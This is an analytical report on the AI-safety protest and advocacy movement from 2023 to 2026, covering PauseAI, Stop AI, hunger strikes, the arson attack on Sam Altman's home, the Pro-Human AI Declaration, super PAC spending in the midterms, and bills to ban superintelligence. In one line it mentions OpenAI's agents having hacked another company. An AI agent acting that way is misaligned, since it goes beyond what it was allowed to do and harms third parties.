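Elmore's third argument was for independence from AI companies, because people who work at them, or who need their permission to test models, have reasons to go easy on them. She thought outside pressure would help these insiders too, because a company worried about its reputation has more reason to let testers in. She had seen this in animal advocacy, where Tyson Foods invested in a lab-grown meat startup while other campaigners attacked the company online.

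The argument that advocacy was neglected was strong in 2023, but it did not show that advocacy works. Elmore's evidence for that came from the campaigns against slavery, for women's suffrage and for Prohibition, which all succeeded. A fair test would include campaigns that failed. Her claim about what the public understands rested mostly on her own experience. Polls from 2023 show that many people readily supported a pause, but not what they understood about it.

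She chose to call for a pause partly because the slogan is hard to distort. Politicians who misunderstand "align AI" might fund more powerful systems, but those who misunderstand "pause AI" will probably still slow something down. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would adopt the slogan and turn his opponents against it. By 2026 a party split seemed to be emerging, but Trump opposed a slowdown.

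### Who controls PauseAI's demand

PauseAI says it would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged. But its national groups are not allowed to contradict its public positions, and the central organization can withdraw their right to use the name. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the demand in the name as a safeguard against "harmful distortions of our goals". PauseAI UK generally defers to organizations such as MIRI on the text of a treaty.

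These rules make sense for a group that expects to grow quickly and fears a takeover by people who dislike AI for unrelated reasons, but they also limit what newcomers can change. In 2026, PauseAI ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used worries about employment to start conversations about catastrophe. PauseAI UK likewise calls job losses a "stepping stone" towards confronting extinction, though it also considers them very important in their own right.

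The British group has also asked for measures that would help people with other concerns. It launched a campaign for a law making developers liable for harm from AI, and began assembling a coalition of organizations to support it.

Much of PauseAI UK's work is closer to ControlAI's than to street protest. In August 2025, it published a letter from over 60 politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google could have had other reasons. PauseAI UK also helped organize a parliamentary debate that December and drafted some of the speeches.

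PauseAI argues for protesting as well, to give politicians a reason to act on what they hear in briefings. It says that at its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. If many politicians feel the same way, ControlAI's briefings would achieve more with a visible movement behind them, but one politician's remark to her hosts is weak evidence that they do.

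### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking led some of its supporters to start a separate group, Stop AI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and shared an interest in civil resistance. They started Stop AI after Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024. Reichstadter left the group in August 2025 after internal disputes. In February 2026, he and another Stop AI member were awaiting trial over nonviolent protests at OpenAI's headquarters a year earlier.

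Reichstadter and Elmore differ on what protest is for. "This is not necessarily about reaching everybody," Reichstadter told UnHerd, and said he was looking for enough people willing to push back. That approach doesn't need majority support or a large crowd.

In September 2025, Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, and a few others fasted elsewhere, including in India. Trazzi had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He told Transformer that the way to pressure a company was to come every day and be "actually annoying". The fasts targeted companies, whereas climate activists had used hunger strikes to press governments.

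On November 23, 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender started another fast outside Anthropic. His main demand was that Anthropic stop pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he also wanted Anthropic to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and to put a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.

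That headline is easy to understand, but the notice was also supposed to explain "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and power. Callender said he would stop if something else, such as work on improving human cognition, became "a better marginal use of my time", a phrase few people outside effective altruism would use. His demands come from the same small field, though no committee or donor seems to have written them.

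He was still fasting on December 2, the tenth day. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) points to a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. A person can expect a catastrophe and still think that fasting or blocking a road would do nothing to prevent it, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign that advocates don't believe their own warnings, though critics might take it as one.

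### Who came to the protests

Trazzi, who had also been a Frame fellow, went on to organize Stop the AI Race. Its best-known demonstration, in March 2026, started outside Anthropic's office, and the speakers included Elmore and Nate Soares of MIRI. Transformer described the main demand as hedged: chief executives should commit to pausing if everyone else does.

Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Most were men and nearly all were white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", and another alluded to the OpenAI board's complaint in 2023 that Sam Altman had not been "consistently candid". The protesters looked much more like the people critics had been describing since 2021 than like those in AI-generated coverage, which showed a dense crowd around a woman with a megaphone and a banner about saving jobs.

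The protest at Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, which mainly demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, also had close ties to the field. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, explained on the forum LessWrong why he was going. He thought Anthropic's plan could conceivably work, but that the company was badly overestimating its ability to carry it out safely. He most wanted to persuade its employees, who he thought should spend their time arguing with their managers or asking politicians for laws that would stop the company.

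London's protesters have been more varied. In February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, which wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI is used, led a march past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI UK says the two groups came in equal numbers and calls the march a success for people from "historically opposed" camps. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while other speakers included an academic who had won a class action against Apple.

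Movements other than PauseAI and Stop the AI Race were starting to organize protests against AI. The nonprofit Irreplaceable, founded in August 2026 by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions, organized a walkout in 50 US cities and college campuses on October 20. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that it called for a pause in development so that the public and Congress could set rules. An organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke outside OpenAI's office, where one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug marched through London on December 5 behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Their demands included controls on AI and an end to huge data center projects.

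The table gives estimates for seven protests, including a September rally that Torrez (2026) describes in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

| Date | Protest | Organizers | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Technology department, London | PauseAI | About 20 | Slashdot |
| February 2026 | March past technology companies, London | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | About 300 | *One year of PauseAI UK* |
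| March 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| September 2026 | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 24 | Torrez |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco (part of a national walkout) | Irreplaceable | About 24 | KQED |
| November 2026 | Rally for a moratorium | PauseAI | About 1,000 | Mills |
| December 2026 | March through central London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Mills |

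Many of the people who worry most about superintelligence live in San Francisco, yet protests there have not clearly grown. Elmore once offered an explanation, saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, protest groups will have to recruit outside the field to grow. PauseAI UK says that many of its members had never taken part in grassroots advocacy before, and considers this a strength.

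Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that rich technology workers' talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers would. The February march fits his view fairly well, since half of the 300 marchers came with a group focused on existing harms. PauseAI's November rally counts against it, if the estimate of 1,000 attendees is right.

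PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled very roughly every seven months, and it hopes for a march of a million people. At that rate, growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years. Reaching the 100,000 people that MIRI wants before it will hold its own march would take almost four years. PauseAI UK imagines that a serious AI disaster, short of extinction, would speed up this growth. People who expect superintelligence very soon would have to count on such a disaster happening in time and on the public drawing the conclusion PauseAI wants.

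### Who paid, and who didn't

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, not counting PauseAI US. In June 2026, it said its money would run out in October and that it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, which PauseAI's central organization paid until mid-2026. When PauseAI UK appealed for donations, it raised about £5,000 from individuals. The French group has done better and pays its own staff, with help from more than a hundred paying members.

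In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) argues that grassroots groups are "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, and may be the most underfunded part of it given how urgent the work is. Gates adds that groups short of money become cautious and miss chances to act, and that new funding would help most if it came within weeks. The post is an appeal by people who know the work well and want more money for it. Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and most of the groups listed described their own work, with no independent check of their claims.

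The sums support Gates's comparison. The Tarbell Center's $26 million in gifts is more than 40 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. By 2026 donors were funding public engagement, but they put far more into journalism and video than into organizing people to turn up and speak for themselves.

Donors may have had good reasons for giving protest groups little money. A donor who saw two dozen people protesting outside a conference could fairly conclude that a popular science video would reach more people for the same money. Donors also have reputations to protect, and a protest group is harder to supervise than a fellowship. The ban on foundations funding political campaigns explains little of the shortage, since, according to Gates, money is short both for ordinary charities and for the type of nonprofit that can lobby freely.

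A less flattering explanation is that some donors could lose a lot of money in a pause. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. No evidence shows that this affected any grant, and Tallinn helps to fund MIRI, which wants a complete halt. But these investments complicate Elmore's argument about independence. If protest groups get the money they want from the field's largest donors, the companies won't be paying them, but they will still depend partly on fortunes that rise and fall with the companies.

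Gates treats the shortage as a mistake for donors to correct. From the critics' point of view, more money from the same people would let PauseAI hire organizers but make it need its members less, which they would see as a new problem. A hundred people paying dues in France are a better answer to the question of who paid than a large grant would be, though dues alone may never fund the campaign PauseAI wants.

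### The radical flank

A movement's radical flank, its most confrontational part, can help or harm its moderates. Elmore relied on this idea when she argued that radical vegans make other animal advocates seem reasonable. The protest researchers at Social Change Lab concluded in a 2025 report on public campaigning about AI that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and that social movements might suit a technology that changes so quickly and unpredictably.

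Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that a radical flank helps when it makes an issue more prominent, because moderate groups then get more attention too. She said it does harm when people associate the whole movement with its worst behavior, particularly violence. Her main example was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with drawing much more attention to insulation, and says moderate groups working on the issue then won real policy changes.

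The Insulate Britain case suggests that an unpopular group can still help its cause. The size of the group's contribution is harder to judge, because gas prices were rising steeply in Britain at the time and would have drawn attention to cold homes anyway. Insulation was also a modest request that most people could accept once they were thinking about it, unlike a worldwide halt to an enormously valuable technology.

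Rogers also argued that the climate movement can include very different groups because they share the overall goal of limiting warming. People worried about AI don't share an overall goal. A roadblock to protest the risk of extinction might therefore do little for screenwriters who want protection from AI in their contracts.

PauseAI tries to get the benefits of protest without becoming part of the radical flank. It describes its marches as a way to show how many people care, and it refuses to work with anyone it expects to encourage violence. Outsiders may not notice the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by someone described as a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups put out statements condemning violence, although PauseAI had no reported part in the incident.

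### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI. Within two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to him.

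Moreno-Gama's known link to PauseAI is the 34 messages he reportedly posted on its public Discord server over about two years. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Posting on a public server does not make someone a member, and the messages do not show that anyone at PauseAI knew of a plan. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

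On July 8, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) also reports that new details about his mental health emerged that day. He had not yet been tried, so his guilt and motive were unproven.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the attack. Transformer argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a movement that could turn their fear into political action. On this view, organizing makes violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do. Transformer pointed out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if frightening messages reliably radicalized people.

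The other lesson is that campaigners should be much more careful about whom they mobilize. Anton Leicht had warned in 2025 that a popular movement would associate serious organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters", and opponents could now cite the attack as an example. The climate comparison is also imperfect, because climate campaigners seldom say that a handful of named people may soon kill everyone on Earth. If the accusation and the reports about Discord are both true, Moreno-Gama had already found a peaceful group that offered him other ways to act, so having such a group available is not always enough to prevent an attack. That doesn't refute the case for organizing, since nobody can count the attacks that organizing has prevented.

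## Coalitions and the 2026 US elections

In 2026, organizations worried about AI catastrophe looked for allies among unions and churches, which have millions of members, local branches, elected leaders and their own priorities. By comparison, about 1,000 people came to PauseAI's largest rally, and roughly as many have pledged to join MIRI's march on Washington. Donors on both sides of the AI debate also spent tens of millions of dollars on the US midterm elections. Allies and candidates are harder to direct than petition signers, because a union can refuse to endorse a text and a politician can rewrite a bill.

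### The meeting in New Orleans

In late January 2026, about 90 people met in New Orleans for a conference on AI without knowing beforehand who else would be there. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that they included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organizers and pro-Trump media figures. Attendees told Nguyen that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited them. They approved the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles that FLI published on March 4.

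FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's futures program, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such events because of their size and money. FLI had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference, which produced its Asilomar principles for AI research. More than 100 prominent technologists attended, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were among those who endorsed the principles.

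The declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists 908 individual signatories and 313 organizations. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. The AI industry had been absent, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has now signed.

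FLI wrote the preamble. The coalition wrote the principles over several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, as Hardin explained in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, couldn't attend but helped with the drafting after months of conversations with Tegmark. Weingarten, whose union members can vote her out, worked on the text before anyone asked her to sign it. This is a real change from FLI's 2025 superintelligence statement, which signatories received as a finished sentence.

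It is harder to tell how much influence the other attendees had. Each principle won approval from at least 94% of them, but the earlier workshops may have already settled the disagreements, or FLI may have invited people who already agreed. The discussions were private, so outsiders can't check whether the group rejected any proposals. A participants' page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists a dozen of FLI's own staff and people from several other catastrophic-risk organizations, alongside civil liberties advocates, clergy, youth organizers and parents who campaign for online safety. FLI hosted the event and presumably paid for most of it.

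### What the allies added, and what they wanted to add

One of the 33 principles repeats the 2025 demand to prohibit superintelligence. Many of the others concern children. Under the principles, companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, and chatbots must be tested before release, as drugs are, to see whether they make users more suicidal. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm, or for prohibited products aimed at children, should face criminal penalties. FLI had called for liability in its 2023 pause letter, but neither that letter nor the 2025 statement included comparable rules on children.

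The principles on concentrated power also go further than FLI's two earlier texts. They oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts of AI companies, and "undue influence" by those companies over the rules that govern them. Other principles would give people control over their personal data and stop companies from exploiting what they learn about users' mental states. These principles are much closer to the concerns of Gebru, Nelson and the digital-rights groups than either earlier text was.

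The declaration is much vaguer about work. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs, but the principles state only that companies should share prosperity broadly and that decisions about AI's role in transforming work should have democratic support. None mentions wages, layoffs or collective bargaining.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's largest union federation, noticed the gap. It endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and published a supplementary statement saying that work must be central to any debate about AI. Its eight additional demands include stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, and a say for workers in AI research and development. It also urged people not to concede that AI adoption is inevitable. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign the principles, although FLI initially told The Verge that it had.

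This is the clearest case so far of an ally publicly stating its own conditions. FLI hosts the supplementary statement on the declaration's website, so readers can see where the union institute wanted more. But the 33 principles did not change, and groups that sign now are endorsing the original text.

The declaration also has no principle on discrimination by AI systems, which was central to the elitism critique, perhaps because progressive and conservative groups would have struggled to agree on one. It leaves out data centers too, which became the main AI issue of the 2026 elections. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page for the general public, fills that gap with a complaint that AI is raising people's energy bills, so anyone who signs for that reason will be supporting a document that doesn't address energy bills.

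FLI also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Javorsky told Nguyen that activists in a room may think they are representative, but "you have to actually validate those with real people". Support for the principles ranged from 69% to about 80%. FLI ran the poll in February, after the attendees had ratified the text, so voters could assess the principles but not propose their own.

### A coalition of organizations

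In September 2026, more than 50 organizations launched a separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of FLI and Frank McCourt, a businessman whose organization Project Liberty campaigns for people to control their own data. FLI and Project Liberty sit on the steering committee with the Canadian research institute Mila, the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network, and Ergo Impact. It is unclear who funds the coalition, though two of the organizations on the committee have wealthy founders.

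The declaration attracted unions and churches, but none sits on the coalition's steering committee. Members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and an AI governance group at Oxford, which employ experts and don't answer to a mass membership. The coalition plans to coordinate policy, design safer AI systems, work with countries other than the United States and China, and develop messages "proven to move people from concern to action". Those messages are meant to mobilize people. A coalition like this can broaden the range of experts and donors who set the agenda, but it gives the public no new way to set it.

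### Humans First and the Sanders bill

Humans First, an advocacy group, tries to recruit from both ends of American politics. Joe Allen, a senior fellow at the group, is a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, and Alex McCoy is the group's head of left coalition. It isn't clear who funds the group. Allen attended the New Orleans meeting and told the others that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement". He said that people could inspire one, but that money and media could not create it. About two weeks after the meeting, FLI launched its advertising campaign of up to $8 million.

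Senator Bernie Sanders was the field's most direct link to Congress. In February 2026, he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Transformer argued that Sanders took up the issue before other politicians because he has spent his career opposing unaccountable billionaires and their friends in government, and preventing superintelligence would require much the same.

Seven months later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) adds that the bill would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced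 AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

This is close to what MIRI has wanted since 2023, although MIRI also wants other countries to stop. The meeting in Berkeley may have influenced Sanders, but by September he had other reasons to act, after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. That month, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were also promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026).

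### Who paid for the elections

FLI is a charity, so it can't campaign for candidates. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the AI groups that spent significant sums into three camps.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
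|---|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million); its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers | AI industry employees, the AFT, a professors' association and Democratic donors |
| Aim | One federal law that overrides state rules, with few limits on developers | Binding rules for the most advanced developers, with support from both parties | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates who accept it |
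| Results in November | Lost its competitive races, apart from one Democrat's win in Florida | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost | Every candidate they targeted lost |

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal races. Leading the Future and other industry-friendly groups accounted for $27.9 million of this, and the other two camps for $44.4 million. On these figures, the side worried about AI catastrophe spent more, though its members often describe themselves as badly outspent. Leading the Future finished with over $20 million unspent. The totals exclude state politics, where Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

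Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit, Public First Action, nearly as much as both safety-minded camps spent on candidates, though the nonprofit may have used some of it for other purposes. The largest known donor on the side of stricter rules was therefore a company that builds the most powerful AI systems. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the industry, told Michigan Public that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

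Anthropic would have to obey any new rules itself, so the money was more than an attack on a rival. But FLI kept companies out of New Orleans because it expected their money to shape the discussion. If the elitism critique applied to Dustin Moskovitz's grants, it applies more strongly to a company that pays to help choose its own regulators, even when it asks for more regulation. The same is true of Andreessen and Brockman.

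Only the AFT both helped draft the declaration and donated to the third camp. Its involvement is a better answer to the question of who paid, because a union's money comes from many dues-paying members. Guardrails Alliance's complaint also differs from the field's. Gage says its camp objects to who controls AI, not to the technology itself.

### What the money bought

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) put them on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 House seats. Because the party did so well, almost anyone who backed Democrats appeared to have chosen well.

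Leading the Future's most prominent loss was in South Carolina, where it spent at least $3.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Gage and Hashim agree that the network did badly but differ on how badly. Gage counts three competitive races that it lost, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as the only competitive race it entered.

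Public First supported Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who won and will go to Congress. Three other Democrats it supported won in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Florida's 25th district is the best test of whether AI money or party mattered more. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, which suggests that voters were not rewarding candidates on the side of AI safety.

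All ten people targeted by the third camp lost, though its two groups counted eleven defeats between them because both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The national swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, who was a Democrat, but one race is little evidence about AI.

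Money probably mattered more in the primaries, where candidates from the same party compete. In North Carolina, Public First's $1.6 million likely helped Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by just over 1,000 votes before a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). But returns were uneven even in the primaries, and by late June, after 35 elections, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were "getting very little in return".

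### How far AI affected votes

Two post-election figures seem to contradict each other. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

The two pollsters seem to have measured different things. Buchanan's poll ranked AI against every other reason for a vote, while a voter in NBC's poll could call AI a major factor and still care more about the cost of living. NBC also combined AI with data centers, which directly affect people's electricity bills and neighborhoods. Buchanan's lower figure is a better guide to how many votes AI decided, though NBC's higher one shows that many people were thinking about it. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries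 Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Hashim judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Its effect is obvious in the local measures, where voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 contests across ten states. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had also campaigned against data centers.

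Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the bolder claim that lawmakers most in favor of AI were most likely to lose. It rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then as AI "boosters", but that number means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. Newsweek's scorecard is more useful on polarization. Lawmakers from the two parties had similar average scores on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centers. Public First had hoped to build support in both parties, and at least on safety, Congress had not yet split along party lines as the field feared.

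Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. That mood could support a ban on superintelligence, a rule about chatbots or a vote against the local data center, and organizers can argue over which to pursue.

### Leicht's case against a movement

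Anton Leicht thinks the field should not try to channel this mood at all. He made this argument in his essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, which he published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out.

Leicht argues that most people who support AI regulation aren't thinking about loss of control, and that years of magazine covers have not turned that concern into a political platform. A movement would therefore have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies, and use very simple claims to hold everyone together. Those other causes are easier to understand and to win votes with. If the leaders can't explain what safety requires next, members will follow someone who talks about their electricity bills. Leicht expects the movement to end up as an "everything bagel" of populist commitments.

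Leicht's second worry is bad policy. Researchers keep changing their minds about which rules would help, because the technology changes. A movement that had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a fixed limit on the computation used for training, would now be demanding something unworkable. A small group of experts can drop an outdated proposal in a week, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed if it is dropped. Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not then unite them behind another.

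Success would also be hard to measure, because nobody can observe a drop in the chance of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits if deaths stop falling. Lawmakers who want to please the movement could pass something that sounds like AI regulation, and neither they nor the movement's members would know whether it made anyone safer.

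Leicht's third concern is that both the public and the experts would lose credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip out a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believes they did so because they thought the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organizing that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls against it as manufactured. Research organizations' opponents would also blame them for whatever the protesters did. He accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, but only when people can tell them apart, which is difficult if the same donors fund both.

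He instead proposes narrower groups that speak for real constituencies. He cites Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers and for artists concerned about copyright. Each group would have its own reason to support particular rules, and none would call itself an AI safety group.

This proposal accepts more of the outside strategy than the essay's title suggests. It also resembles part of what happened in New Orleans, where unions and parents' groups brought their own members and demands. Leicht would presumably object to FLI's next step, combining them under one broad declaration and advertising it.

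### McCoy's reply

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the field's "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not the field takes part, and that the organized constituencies that do take part will shape the result. He said that if the AI safety community won't engage in politics, "its concerns will be left out".

McCoy thinks that a cause with only persuasion, however good its arguments, will always be weaker than an industry with money and political influence unless it joins with groups that can "lend their power together". Organizers on the left often say that a campaign should put the people most affected at its center. McCoy follows that advice for the practical reason that those people will fight the hardest.

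He also disputes that other causes are a distraction. He sees the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centers as symptoms of a group of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power. People who fear superintelligence and people who fear losing their jobs can then oppose the same companies for related reasons. This shared opposition is more useful for organizing a march than for writing a bill, because a law that protects workers from replacement might do nothing to stop a dangerous system inside a laboratory, and a treaty on superintelligence might not save any jobs.

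### The bills in Congress

Two bills in Congress bear directly on this argument: the Sanders and Casar ban, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets on January 3 unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

The Sanders bill counts against Leicht's prediction of capture, because a populist senator with a large following of his own took up the field's most extreme demand and kept superintelligence in the title. The bill gives more support to Leicht's worry about policy. Reason objected that it would criminalize AI systems that people already use, and a ban that broad would be hard to pass and perhaps harder to enforce. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI,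 so at least one sponsor was able to change his request without a revolt.

Data centers fit Leicht's argument better. Hashim thinks Congress might now consider moratoria on building them, and cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. Some people who fear superintelligence would welcome any limit on computing power, but voters were mostly concerned about their bills and neighborhoods, and companies could respond by building elsewhere. A moratorium is therefore the kind of loosely related policy Leicht had in mind. But as McCoy argues, safety campaigners did not create the opposition to data centers, so staying out of politics would not have prevented it.

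McCoy's prediction looks too strong. Congress had bills on the most advanced models even though no large organized constituency demanded such rules. Briefings, company money and the summer's incidents probably all contributed. Public pressure may matter more for how strict the final law is. Hashim expects that in early 2027 Congress, with a large Democratic majority and a weakened industry lobby, will pass a law tougher than the FRONTIER Act. It would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and have less power to override state laws. Experts ask for detailed rules like these, and voters angry about something else may have made them possible.

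President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks the defeat makes him more likely to do so, but not certain. Companies will face closer scrutiny in any case. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises them to expect more congressional oversight and enforcement, and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, because investigators may compare those promises with what the companies do.

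Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters backed guardrails for AI in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Buchanan's 1% is weak evidence for the first claim, although the polls on regulation support her. Voters chose between candidates who disagreed about far more than AI, and she and her colleagues will have to decide which guardrails voters meant.

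## Citizens' assemblies: asking the public to write the demand

After the 2026 midterms, members of Congress had to guess which rules for AI their voters wanted. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how people would judge different proposals. In a citizens' assembly, people write their own proposals. Cremer and Kemp called for this form of deliberation in 2021. Several assemblies have since discussed AI, but none with randomly chosen members seems to have focused on superintelligence.

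### How an assembly works

Organizers usually first invite many people at random. Those who volunteer enter a second lottery, weighted so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes political views. Over several days, members hear experts, talk in small groups and vote on recommendations. Facilitators make sure everyone speaks, and may plan the seating so that each table has a mix of backgrounds and opinions.

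DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, counts over 1,000 assemblies and similar meetings worldwide. Organizers often forward only the proposals that more than 75% of members support, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Assemblies' decisions are not always binding. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee considers an assembly's recommendations and reports on them to the government, but most governments have no such procedure.

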